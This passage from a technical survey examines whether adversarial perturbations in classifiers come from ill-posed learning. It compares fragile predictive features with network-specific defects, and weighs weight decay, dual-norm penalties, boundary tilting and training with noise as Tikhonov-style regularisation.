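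Liu and Hansen prove that neural networks can represent stable classifiers. Take any classification function $f$ and any distance $r > 0$. On a closed and bounded set of inputs, some network gives the same label as $f$ wherever the margin exceeds $r$. The proof has four steps:

1. For each category $i$, let $H_i(x)$ be the margin of $x$ if $f(x) = i$, and 0 otherwise. The largest $H_i(x)$ then identifies the correct category.
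2. These scores are continuous, and together they have a Lipschitz constant of 1, because moving an input changes its distance to the boundary by no more than the length of the move.
3. Networks can approximate any continuous function on such a set as closely as one likes, so some network stays within $r/2$ of $H$ everywhere.
4. At an input with a margin above $r$, the network's score for the correct category is above $r/2$, and its other scores are below $r/2$.

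Suppose every real photograph lies more than 1 from the true boundary, and we choose $r = 0.1$. A photograph changed by less than 0.9 is still more than 0.1 from the boundary, so the network still labels it correctly.

Another of their theorems covers the whole set of inputs. For any measurable $f$ and any finite list of examples, some network fits the examples with positive margins, disagrees with $f$ only on a set of inputs of arbitrarily small volume, and has a class stability at most slightly below that of $f$. The theorem uses a version of the margin that ignores sets of zero volume, so all three classifiers on the interval have a class stability of 1 under it. The theorem is therefore less reassuring against an attacker, who deliberately looks for rare inputs.

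These results differ from those for MRI, where Gottschling and colleagues proved that accuracy can force a method to be unstable. A classifier can be both accurate and stable if the true categories are well separated, so discontinuity alone doesn't explain adversarial perturbations. But Liu and Hansen leave open whether anyone can compute a network that is both, and they note that training pushes the scores towards the labels instead of the margins $H$, so it usually produces a different network.

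### Many functions fit the same examples

Learning a classifier violates the uniqueness condition. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) calls learning ill-posed because many functions reach a very small training loss, but only some do well on new inputs.

A small example shows how this could produce a fragile classifier. The training set has one positive input, $(1, 0)$, and one negative input, $(-1, 0)$, and the score is $x_1 + c\,x_2$. Every value of $c$ gives the same training scores, 1 and −1, and so the same loss. But the margin of both inputs is $1/\sqrt{1+c^2}$, which is 1 for $c = 0$ and only 0.01 for $c = 100$. Gradient descent never changes $c$, because $x_2$ is zero in both examples, so $c$ keeps its initial value. A Tikhonov penalty on $c$ would bring it to zero. The ill-posedness explanation is entirely right in this example,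 because the fragility comes from a weight that the data do not determine, and the smallest solution is also the most stable.

However, regularisation doesn't always restore uniqueness everywhere. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks* studies a penalty on the Lipschitz constant of the score, assuming that all real inputs lie on a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the input space. With a strictly convex loss and unlimited data, any two minimisers agree on that surface. They also have the same Lipschitz constant, but they can still differ away from the surface, where an adversarial perturbation may take the input.

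Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues (2023), in *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning*, construct a case in which a stable and an unstable network have nearly equal weights and both reach zero loss. In a 100-dimensional version, for example, the positive inputs are the corners of a cube that extends from −0.1 to 0.1 in every coordinate. The negative inputs are as far from the origin as the corners, but each has at least one coordinate above 0.2 or below −0.2.

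The unstable network labels exactly this cube "positive". It classifies every input correctly, but each positive input sits on a corner of the cube. A tiny random change keeps such an input inside the cube only if all 100 coordinates move inwards, which has a probability of $2^{-100}$. The stable network uses a cube from −0.15 to 0.15 instead. It also classifies every input correctly, and no change shorter than 0.05 alters the label of any input.

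Both networks compare each coordinate with the edge of a cube, so they have the same weights and differ only in their biases, the constants added to the weighted sums. With a ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, multiplying all the weights and biases by 0.01 changes no labels and leaves the biases only 0.0005 apart. Smaller multipliers bring the networks arbitrarily close together. In a simpler example from von Berg and colleagues, the scores $0.001\tanh(x)$ and $-0.001\tanh(x)$ have weights only 0.002 apart but give opposite labels at every input except zero.

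Bastounis and colleagues conclude that limiting the weights or the Lipschitz constant does not always make a network robust. In their construction, shrinking the weights can make the score before the final threshold arbitrarily flat, but it does not move the unstable boundary. The larger cube is not safe in general either, because the "stable" network would fail in the same way if the positive inputs lay on that cube's corners instead.

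Their loss, however, depends only on the network's final answer of 0 or 1, whereas the hinge loss depends on the score and equals 1 for an input on the boundary. Any score function with zero hinge loss and a Lipschitz constant of $L$ keeps every training input at least $1/L$ from the boundary. Limiting $L$ therefore helps when the loss also penalises scores near zero. The construction also places the data exactly on the boundary, and it doesn't show that training would find the unstable network.

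### When no best classifier exists

Existence can fail too. The logistic loss, $\ln(1 + e^{-y f(x)})$ for labels $y = \pm 1$, is always positive but approaches zero as a correct score grows. If a permitted score function gets every training label right, multiplying it by any number above 1 lowers the loss, so there may be no minimiser. With the score $wx$ and training inputs ±1, labelled by their signs, the average loss is 0.31 at $w = 1$, 0.0067 at $w = 5$ and 0.000045 at $w = 10$, and it keeps falling as $w$ grows, so no $w$ minimises it.

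Adding $\lambda w^2$ to the loss restores a minimiser. But the boundary in this example is at zero for every positive $w$, with or without the penalty, so the lack of a minimiser does not cause fragility.

### Fragile features that predict the label

So far, non-uniqueness is the best candidate for a link between ill-posed learning and adversarial perturbations. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offer a rival account in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, arguing that images contain patterns that predict the label on new images, even though a change too small to notice can reverse them. A classifier trained for accuracy alone is likely to use such patterns because they improve its accuracy.

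They define a feature as any function $\varphi$ from inputs to numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,\varphi(x)\,] > 0,$$

and robustly useful if this average stays positive under the worst permitted change to each input:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|h\| \le \varepsilon} y\,\varphi(x+h)\Big] > 0 .$$

A fragile feature is useful but not robustly useful. The brightness score of Fawzi and colleagues is an extreme case. After scaling, it equals the label on every image, so its usefulness is 1, the highest possible value. With a perturbation budget of twice the margin, its usefulness falls to −1.

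Ilyas and colleagues study the idea with two Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, one per category. In a two-dimensional example, the category means are $(1, 0.1)$ and $(-1, -0.1)$, and the coordinates have standard deviations of 1 and 0.05. The second coordinate differs little between the categories, but it varies so little within each that it is the better predictor. The Bayes classifier weights each coordinate by its mean divided by its variance, which gives the score $x_1 + 40x_2$.

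| Classifier | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack, $\ell_2$ budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier, $x_1 + 40x_2$ | 98.7% | 9.0% |
| First coordinate only | 84.1% | 78.8% |
| Both coordinates, with 0.1 added to each variance | 86.6% | 79.2% |

Nothing is underdetermined here. The most accurate classifier is unique, unlimited data would lead to it, and it is fragile.

The last row adds 0.1 to each variance, much as Tikhonov's filter adds $\alpha$ to $\sigma^2$. This lowers the weight on the second coordinate from 40 times the weight on the first to about the same. Ilyas and colleagues prove that training against an $\ell_2$ adversary has a similar effect in their Gaussian model, since it learns the correct means but inflates the variances. Regularisation can therefore help even if their account is right. But it does so by discarding useful information, which lowers accuracy, whereas in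 the example with the free weight $c$ it did not lower accuracy.

The two accounts can also overlap. In the line images of Fawzi and colleagues, brightness and line direction each predict the label perfectly. Brightness is a fragile feature, but the data do not determine which of the two a classifier should use.

### Training on images with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, so that an ordinary network put it in a different category. They then labelled the image with that category, so to a person the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. A new network trained on this set still classified 63.3% of unaltered test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% after normal training. This suggests that the alterations contained patterns useful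 for classifying real photographs and did not only exploit quirks of the first network.

In that version, Ilyas and colleagues chose $t$ at random. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that the perturbations also carry faint traces of robust features, which explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in one such experiment. Another version avoids this problem by always choosing the same wrong category for each true one, such as labelling every dog as a cat. Robust features then predict the wrong category on the test set. Accuracy was lower, at 43.7%, but still far above chance.

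Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can also learn from unaltered images whose training labels are all wrong, and described the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues as a special case of learning from a model's errors. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that this is compatible with their account. A model that associates green backgrounds with frogs will mislabel some other green pictures as frogs, and a new model trained on those labels will learn the same association, which helps somewhat in classifying real photographs.

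Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the fragile features. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network represented the two almost identically in its last hidden layer. The adjusted images should contain mainly the features this network uses. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026).

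| Training | No attack | 3/255 ($\ell_\infty$) | 8/255 ($\ell_\infty$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary, adjusted images | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |

Changing only the images made ordinary training much more robust at the smaller budget, which suggests that the data matter. The benefit almost disappeared at the larger budget. Crawford and colleagues attribute this to fragile features that remain in the adjusted images, because most successful attacks at 8/255 on the network trained on those images also changed the answers of separately trained copies. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) also found limited robustness under AutoAttack in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*.

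Li and colleagues raise a further objection. They trained networks on images containing only fragile features, using three methods that learn without labels, and then tested how well a simple classifier could use what the networks had learned. In the worst case on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 31% of what the same method achieved with the original images, compared with 79% for robust features. They conclude that fragile features are shortcuts that work for particular training methods. This makes it doubtful that the features capture anything meaningful about the objects in the pictures. But the rival account requires only that the features predict labels on new images, which they do in supervised training.

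### Defects without predictive features

Some adversarial perturbations fit the idea of a defect in one network. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, searched for changes of at most 8/255 that would fool one CIFAR-10 network while ten others, trained from different random starting weights, still classified the image correctly. The search succeeded for 98.6% of images. Only 0.8% of these attacks also fooled a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% of ordinary attacks. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with these perturbations, the network trained on the relabelled images was right on only 2.5% of real photographs. It had learned the wrong labels from the visible content of the images and learned nothing useful from the perturbations.

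Nakkiran also built a task without fragile features. A network must tell all-white images from all-black ones, where the pixels are slightly noisy and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. But a network trained on 10,000 images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, failed on almost all test images after a change of 0.01. Stopping the training after one pass through the data gave a robust classifier.

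That result is close to what regularisation theory would predict, since early stopping and Morozov's discrepancy principle both avoid fitting data more closely than the noise level. Engstrom and colleagues accept that such defects exist, and claim only that repairing them will not remove the perturbations that exploit predictive features.

### Telling the two causes apart

The two accounts differ on whether a perturbation made for one network should fool another trained separately. If fragility comes from an undetermined direction, like the weight $c$, each network should end up with its own arbitrary value, and perturbations should rarely transfer. If it comes from a predictive feature of the data, separately trained networks should all tend to learn that feature, and perturbations should transfer more often. In the MNIST experiment of Szegedy and colleagues, perturbations transferred between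 networks trained on separate halves of the data, which favours predictive features. Transfer isn't conclusive, since networks of similar design might fill gaps in the data in similar ways. The relabelling experiment is a stronger test because it measures accuracy on new, unaltered photographs.

Crawford and colleagues used transfer to estimate how often each cause is responsible. For every successful attack on a CIFAR-10 network, they measured how much the perturbation changed the average output of four retrained copies, then divided this change by the typical difference in output between real images of the two categories. A value near 1 means the copies' output also changes category, and a value near 0 means the perturbation exploits a defect specific to the attacked network. Counting values below 0.05 as defects gives the following shares.

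| Budget ($\ell_\infty$) | Share of successful attacks that exploit a defect |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 51.4% |
| 3/255 | 32.3% |
| 5/255 | 10.4% |
| 8/255 | 0.1% |

The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, and raising it from 0.01 to 0.10 changes the share at 1/255 from 23.1% to 64.3%. The copies also share a training set, so any defect they all acquire by fitting the same wrong labels would count as a predictive feature. The near-zero share at 8/255 shows only what ordinary attacks exploit at that budget, because Nakkiran searched specifically for defects at the same budget and found them for almost every image.

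The two causes also respond differently to the same training method. Crawford and colleagues tested sharpness-aware minimisation, which keeps the loss low even when the weights change slightly. At 1/255, it reduced the share of attacks that exploit defects from 51.4% to 9.2% and raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the average change per pixel needed to alter the predictive features stayed at 0.013, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network. At 8/255, robust accuracy was still below 1%.

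## Penalties on the size of the weights

The most direct way to apply Tikhonov's penalty to classification is to add $\lambda\|w\|_2^2$, a multiple of the sum of the squared weights, to the training loss. For a linear model with squared loss, statisticians call this ridge regression. For neural networks it is usually called weight decay, because in plain gradient descent the penalty multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step. If premise 4 of the ill-posedness explanation is right, this penalty is the obvious remedy to try. In linear models it can work very well, but only against some attacks.

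### Matching the penalty to the attack

Changing the input $x$ by $h$ shifts a linear score $w \cdot x + b$ by $w \cdot h$. If each coordinate of $x$ can change by at most $\varepsilon$ (an $\ell_\infty$ budget), the largest shift is $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, as in the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues.

Two weight vectors can have the same ridge penalty even though attacks affect them very differently. For example, a spread-out vector might have 10,000 entries that are each 0.01 or −0.01, while a concentrated vector of the same length has a single entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere. Both have an $\ell_2$ norm of 1, so their ridge penalties are equal.

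| Permitted change to the input | Largest shift, spread-out weights | Largest shift, concentrated weights |
|---|---|---|
| Every value by up to 0.01 ($\ell_\infty$) | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| Total length up to 0.01 ($\ell_2$) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A single value by up to 1 | 0.01 | 1.0 |

In general, the largest shift is $\varepsilon$ times the dual norm of the weights, which is the largest value of $w \cdot h$ over all $h$ of size at most 1. The dual of the $\ell_2$ norm is itself, and the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms are dual to each other. A penalty therefore limits an attack directly only if it uses the norm dual to the attacker's. Ridge regression does this for $\ell_2$ attacks. It limits $\ell_\infty$ attacks only through the inequality $\|w\|_1 \le \sqrt d\,\|w\|_2$, which gives a bound 100 times weaker when $d = 10{,}000$.

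### Squared loss under attack

For linear regression, the same argument gives an exact formula for adversarial training. Let $r = y - w\cdot x$ be the residual, the difference between the target and the prediction. An attack changes it to $r - w\cdot h$, and $w \cdot h$ can take any value from $-\varepsilon\|w\|_q$ to $\varepsilon\|w\|_q$, where $\|\cdot\|_q$ is the dual norm. The attacker picks whichever end moves the residual further from zero, so the worst squared loss is

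$$\big(|r| + \varepsilon\|w\|_q\big)^2 = r^2 + 2\varepsilon|r|\,\|w\|_q + \varepsilon^2\|w\|_q^2 .$$

For an $\ell_2$ attack, the first and last terms together are the ridge objective with $\lambda = \varepsilon^2$. The middle term is never larger than the other two combined, because $2ab \le a^2 + b^2$. *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2022) uses this to show that the average loss under attack is between one and two times the ridge objective. Ridge regression with $\lambda = \varepsilon^2$ therefore has a training loss under $\ell_2$ attack at most twice the lowest that any linear model can achieve. This comes close to proving premise 4 for linear regression under $\ell_2$ attacks.

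A model can have a small ridge penalty and still be vulnerable to an $\ell_\infty$ attack. In an example from Ribeiro and Schön, each of $m$ inputs is $y/\sqrt m$, where $y$ is the target, plus random noise of similar size. Giving every input a weight of $1/\sqrt m$ averages out most of the noise and leaves a mean squared error of $1/m$. These weights have an $\ell_2$ norm of 1 for every $m$, but their $\ell_1$ norm is $\sqrt m$. With 10,000 inputs, the error is 0.0001, but an attacker can raise it to about 0.012 by moving each input by 0.001, about 7% of its typical size.

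Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, work out when adversarial training gives the same solution as a familiar penalty. Suppose that all the targets are positive, every input variable averages zero, and the weights are small enough that no prediction exceeds its target. Every residual is then positive or zero, so the average of $|r|$ is just the average target $\bar y$, whatever the weights. The average loss under attack becomes

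$$\text{average of } r^2 \;+\; 2\varepsilon\bar y\,\|w\|_q + \varepsilon^2\|w\|_q^2 ,$$

so the penalty depends only on the norm of the weights. An $\ell_2$ attack leads to a ridge solution. An $\ell_\infty$ attack leads to a solution of the lasso, which is least squares with the penalty $\lambda\|w\|_1$ and tends to set many weights to exactly zero. The matching ridge parameter isn't $\varepsilon^2$, however, but $\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon\bar y/\|w\|_2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\bar y = 1$ and $\|w\|_2 = 0.5$, that is 0.21 instead of 0.01.

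The methods differ more when there are more weights than examples and many weight vectors fit the data exactly. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, ridge regression approaches the smallest of these, the minimum-norm interpolator. Adversarial training gives the smallest exact fit, measured in the dual norm, for every budget below a certain threshold. A single training example with an input of length 1 and a target of 1 shows why. The best weights are some multiple $t$ of the input, and an $\ell_2$ attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ makes the loss $(|1-t| + \varepsilon t)^2$. The minimum stays at $t = 1$, an exact fit, until $\varepsilon$ passes 1, when it jumps to $t = 0$. Ridge regression gives $t = 1/(1+\lambda)$, which shrinks gradually as $\lambda$ grows. Adversarial training with a small budget can therefore fit every noisy label exactly, which Morozov's discrepancy principle is designed to prevent.

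The standard error bound for the lasso requires $\lambda$ to grow in proportion to the noise in the targets. Ribeiro and colleagues prove a similar bound for $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training, with the advantage that the right $\varepsilon$ does not depend on the noise level. This is possible because the middle term of the loss contains $|r|$, so the penalty grows automatically when the data are noisy. Bakushinskii's veto does not rule out such a bound, because the choice of $\varepsilon$ relies on the noise being random.

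These similarities also appear in real data. Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022), in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, fitted linear models to the records of 442 diabetes patients. As the budget grew, the weights from $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training changed in much the same way as those from the lasso, and those from $\ell_2$ training resembled those from ridge regression. But $\ell_2$ training set all the weights to zero at a budget of about 0.3, while ridge regression only shrinks them gradually.

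### Weight decay against adversarial training

Adversarial training of a linear classifier also puts the dual norm inside the loss. For the logistic loss and an $\ell_\infty$ attack, Goodfellow and colleagues obtain

$$\ln\!\big(1 + e^{-(y f(x) - \varepsilon\|w\|_1)}\big).$$

An ordinary $\ell_1$ penalty adds $\lambda\|w\|_1$ outside the logarithm, so its effect doesn't depend on how well the classifier does. Inside the logarithm, the penalty's effect fades once the classifier is confident and correct. If $\varepsilon\|w\|_1 = 1$, the attack raises the loss by 0.62 for an example with a score of 0, but by only 0.011 for one with a score of 5 for the correct class. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore consider weight decay too pessimistic. When they applied an $\ell_1$ penalty to the first layer of a network for MNIST, a coefficient of 0.0025 kept the training error above 5%, and smaller coefficients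 brought no benefit. Adversarial training with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ reduced this type of network's error under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" introduces the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$ in each input value, in the direction that raises the loss. For a linear score, this is the strongest possible $\ell_\infty$ attack of that size. The attack also works on deep networks, which is the paper's main evidence that they behave almost linearly and so that its linear explanation applies to them.

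In *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) returned to one of the original examples, a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s, and found that weight decay worked better than its reputation suggested. The table gives error rates with and without an attack of $\varepsilon = 0.25$, an easily visible change equal to a quarter of the range from black to white.

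| Training | Error, no attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty (Goodfellow and colleagues) | 1.6% | 99% |
| $\ell_2$ penalty, $\lambda = 3.25$ | about 4% | 64% |
| $\ell_1$ penalty, $\lambda = 3.25$ | about 4% | 43% |
| Adversarial training, $\varepsilon = 0.25$ | about 4% | about 29% |

At the same ordinary error, the $\ell_1$ penalty protects better than the $\ell_2$ penalty against an $\ell_\infty$ attack, as expected from the dual-norm argument. Adversarial training protects better still, but Galloway and colleagues defeated the adversarially trained model by completely changing about 20 pixels. An $\ell_2$-penalised model was reasonably robust to both attacks. This also fits the dual-norm argument, since a small $\ell_1$ norm favours concentrated weights, which are the most vulnerable to large changes in a few values.

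They also dispute that the penalty inside the loss switches off. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the classifier was confidently correct on few examples after the attack, so the penalty acted like an ordinary $\ell_1$ penalty for much of the training.

### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, reject the linear explanation. They accept that the shift in the score grows with the number of inputs, but point out that the score usually grows too. To test this, they enlarged images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear support vector machine on each version. In both cases, it took an average change of about 0.16 per pixel to make 99% of test digits switch category. They also built a task in which a linear classifier has no adversarial perturbations. The left half of every image is random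 noise, and the right half is black in one category and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half, so changing its answer requires turning the right half visibly grey.

On their account, a linear classifier is fragile when its boundary is tilted. The natural reference is the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an input to the category with the closer average image. Let $D$ be the distance between the two averages, and $\theta$ the angle between the weight vectors of the trained classifier and the nearest-centroid classifier. Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, show that for categories of equal size the average distance from the training images to the boundary, counted as negative for misclassified images, is

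$$\tfrac12 D\cos\theta .$$

As $\theta$ approaches 90 degrees, this distance goes to zero. The classifier can remain accurate, because tilting its boundary towards a direction in which the images hardly vary need not change many of their labels.

Ridge regression shows how such a tilt arises and how Tikhonov's penalty removes it. If the input directions are uncorrelated with one another, least squares gives a weight of $c/v$ to a direction with variance $v$ and covariance $c$ with the label, and ridge regression gives $c/(v+\lambda)$. Suppose the main direction has $v = 1$ and $c = 0.5$. Another direction has $v = 10^{-6}$ and a correlation of 0.01 with the label, which is about what chance produces in 10,000 examples, so $c = 10^{-5}$.

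| | Weight, main direction | Weight, low-variance direction | Tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.5 | 10 | 87° |
| Ridge, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 0.495 | 0.001 | 0.1° |

The weight of 10 hardly affects the output for ordinary inputs, which vary by only about 0.001 in that direction, but an attacker can move an input much further. The ill-posedness explanation works best in cases like this, where chance patterns in the training data produce a large, useless component of the solution and the filter from the theory of inverse problems suppresses it.

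The 3s and 7s behave similarly. Tanay and Griffin found that the boundary tilted by about 4 degrees with the strongest penalty they tried and about 83 degrees with the weakest. This difference in tilt makes the average distance to the boundary about eight times smaller with the weakest penalty. Test error was lowest at an intermediate penalty. Weakening the penalty to that level made the classifier more accurate as well as more fragile, so both causes of fragility from the previous section, predictive features and defects, occur even in this small linear problem.

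The result depends on measuring the weights in units of pixels. Whitening, a common form of preprocessing, rescales every direction to have the same variance. A weight of 1,000 on a direction with a standard deviation of 0.001 is then penalised no more than a weight of 1 on a direction with a standard deviation of 1, so the penalty no longer discourages the tilt. After whitening, a classifier with a test error of only 1.5% had a tilt of almost exactly 90 degrees, and changes of about $10^{-18}$ in pixel distance were enough to make it misclassify inputs.

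### Why the argument fails for deep networks

In a linear model the weights are the slope of the score, but in a deep network the two are much less closely related. In a ten-layer ReLU network without biases, multiplying every weight by 0.9 reduces the weight penalty by 19% and multiplies every score by $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$, but changes no label or margin. Weight decay can still affect the boundary by changing the scale of the scores during training, since smaller scores make correctly classified examples count for more in the loss.

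Scale can also move from one layer to another. Multiplying one layer by 10 and the next by 0.1 leaves every score unchanged. If each layer had a sum of squared weights of 1, however, the penalty on the two rises from 2 to 100.01. Among all the rescaled versions of the same network, the penalty is lowest when every layer has the same norm, and for $K$ layers its value is then

$$K\,\big(\|W_1\|_F\,\|W_2\|_F\cdots\|W_K\|_F\big)^{2/K},$$

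where the Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In effect, weight decay penalises the product of the layer norms.

This product is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, but it is even looser than the product Szegedy and colleagues calculated for AlexNet. The Frobenius norm adds up how much a layer stretches inputs in every direction, while the Lipschitz constant depends only on the direction it stretches most. A layer that only rotates a list of 1,000 numbers has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a Frobenius norm of about 32. For ten such layers, the product of the Frobenius norms is $10^{15}$, although the network's Lipschitz constant is at most 1.

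### When small weights favour a fragile network

Weight decay can even favour the less robust of two networks that fit the same data. One example, based on a construction in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022), has 3,000 training inputs with 10,000 values each. The inputs all have length 100 and are at right angles to one another, and half belong to each of two categories. Two networks, each with one hidden layer, give every training input a score of exactly 1 or −1, with the correct sign.

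- **A shared detector for each category.** One hidden unit adds up the similarity of the input to all the positive examples, and another does the same for the negative examples. The score is the difference between the two. The sum of the squared weights is 2.3.
- **A separate detector for each example.** Each of 3,000 hidden units responds only to inputs close to one training example. The sum of the squared weights and biases is about 6,000.

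The network with shared detectors has much smaller weights, but a change of length 1.8 brings any training input to the network's decision boundary. That change makes the input less similar to all the examples in its own category and more similar to all the others. The network with separate detectors withstands every change of length up to 25.

Vardi and colleagues prove that this preference affects training. Once the network fits all the labels, gradient descent on the logistic loss in very small steps tends towards the same kind of solution, even without a penalty. The solution satisfies the optimality conditions for the smallest weights that give every training input a correct score of size at least 1. For nearly orthogonal data like these, every network that satisfies the conditions has a single short perturbation that changes the predicted category of every training example when it is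 added to inputs in one category and subtracted from inputs in the other. The theorem requires fewer examples than input dimensions, or at least few examples with the lowest score, but in experiments the same perturbation also flipped the predictions for almost all the examples in much larger datasets. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) proves a similar result for data in well-separated clusters, where the fragile networks also classify new inputs well.

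### Where weight decay does help

Weight decay helps more in directions that the training data do not cover at all. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, study data confined to a flat subspace of the input space. Real images come fairly close to this, since 153 of the 784 directions in MNIST account for 95% of the variance. Without weight decay, training changes each first-layer weight vector only by adding multiples of the training inputs, so the part perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random initial value. The network's output therefore changes steeply in these perpendicular directions, which an attacker can exploit.

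With weight decay, the perpendicular part of the weights shrinks at every step, and nothing in the loss restores it. If each step removes 0.01% of it, less than 1% remains after 50,000 steps. The earlier example with the free weight $c$ is a small version of this. Melamed and colleagues show that a sufficiently large $\ell_2$ penalty, or smaller initial weights, makes the network more robust to perpendicular perturbations. *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) proves that weight decay also makes networks without activations more robust to random noise in the measurements of an inverse problem.

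There is less evidence from trained non-linear networks. Tanay and Griffin trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with two levels of weight decay, 0.0001 and 0.1. The higher level reduced the test error from 1.6% to 1.2%, and the perturbations needed to fool the network were larger and more meaningful to a person. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) reports an indirect link between weight decay and robustness. Late in training, the linear pieces that make up a network's score function become less densely packed around the data, and robustness improves at about the same time. This drop in density came earlier with more weight decay.

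When engineers say that weight decay "stabilises" training, they are usually referring to how the weights move during training. Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, find that it slows the growth of the loss's curvature with respect to the weights, which is a different property from sensitivity to the input. Tanay and Griffin report that, for deeper models on harder datasets, weight decay seemed to help less as the model became more non-linear.

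## Penalties on sensitivity to the input

In a deep network, the size of the weights is a poor guide to how steeply the score changes with the input, so penalising the steepness itself is a more direct remedy. This also avoids the weak point in premise 3 of the ill-posedness explanation, because the penalty reduces sensitivity to the input whether or not ill-posed learning is the cause.

### Training with random noise

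An old way to make a network less sensitive is to add fresh random noise to every training input at every step. Bishop proved in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (1995) that for small noise this is equivalent to adding one of Tikhonov's penalties.

Let the noise $\xi$ average zero, with an independent error of standard deviation $\eta$ in each input value. For small noise,

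$$f(x+\xi) \approx f(x) + \xi\cdot\nabla f(x) + \tfrac12\,\xi^{T}H\xi ,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $f$. Now square the error $f(x+\xi)-y$, average over the noise and keep everything up to order $\eta^2$. Terms with a single factor of $\xi$ average to zero, $(\xi\cdot\nabla f)^2$ averages to $\eta^2\|\nabla f\|_2^2$, and $\xi^{T}H\xi$ averages to $\eta^2\Delta f$, where $\Delta f$ is the sum of the second derivatives $\partial^2 f/\partial x_i^2$. The result is

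$$(f-y)^2 + \eta^2\|\nabla f\|_2^2 + \eta^2 (f-y)\,\Delta f .$$

(Bishop's paper has an extra factor of ½ in the last term, which does not affect the conclusion.) The last term has no lower limit, so it would make a poor penalty. Bishop shows that it drops out at the optimum:

1. Averaged over the labels that occur at $x$, the term becomes $\eta^2\,(f(x)-m(x))\,\Delta f(x)$, where $m(x)$ is the average label.
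2. Without noise, the function with the lowest squared error is $m$ itself.
3. The noise changes the objective by an amount of order $\eta^2$, so the best function with noise differs from $m$ by an amount of order $\eta^2$.
4. The term is therefore of order $\eta^4$, which is negligible for small noise.

The remaining terms are the squared error and $\eta^2$ times the average of $\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2$ over the data. The second term is Tikhonov's penalty on the slope, with $\lambda = \eta^2$ and more weight where inputs are common. For a linear score, the second derivatives are zero and the calculation is exact, so training with noise is ridge regression. For other scores, the proof assumes small noise, plenty of data and a network flexible enough to come close to $m$.

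Bishop repeats the calculation for the logistic loss. If $s$ is the score and $p$ the probability the network assigns to the first category, the penalty is $\tfrac12\eta^2\,p(1-p)\|\nabla s\|_2^2$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 when $p = 0.99$, so the noise mainly flattens the score around inputs for which the network gives the two categories similar probabilities.

### The worst case to first order

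An attacker chooses the change $h$ instead of leaving it to chance. For a small budget, the loss at $x+h$ is roughly $\mathcal{L}(x) + h\cdot\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x)$. The largest value of $h\cdot\nabla_x\mathcal{L}$ within the budget is $\varepsilon$ times the dual norm of the gradient, as with the weights of a linear score, so

$$\max_{\|h\|\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}(x+h) \;\approx\; \mathcal{L}(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x)\|_* .$$

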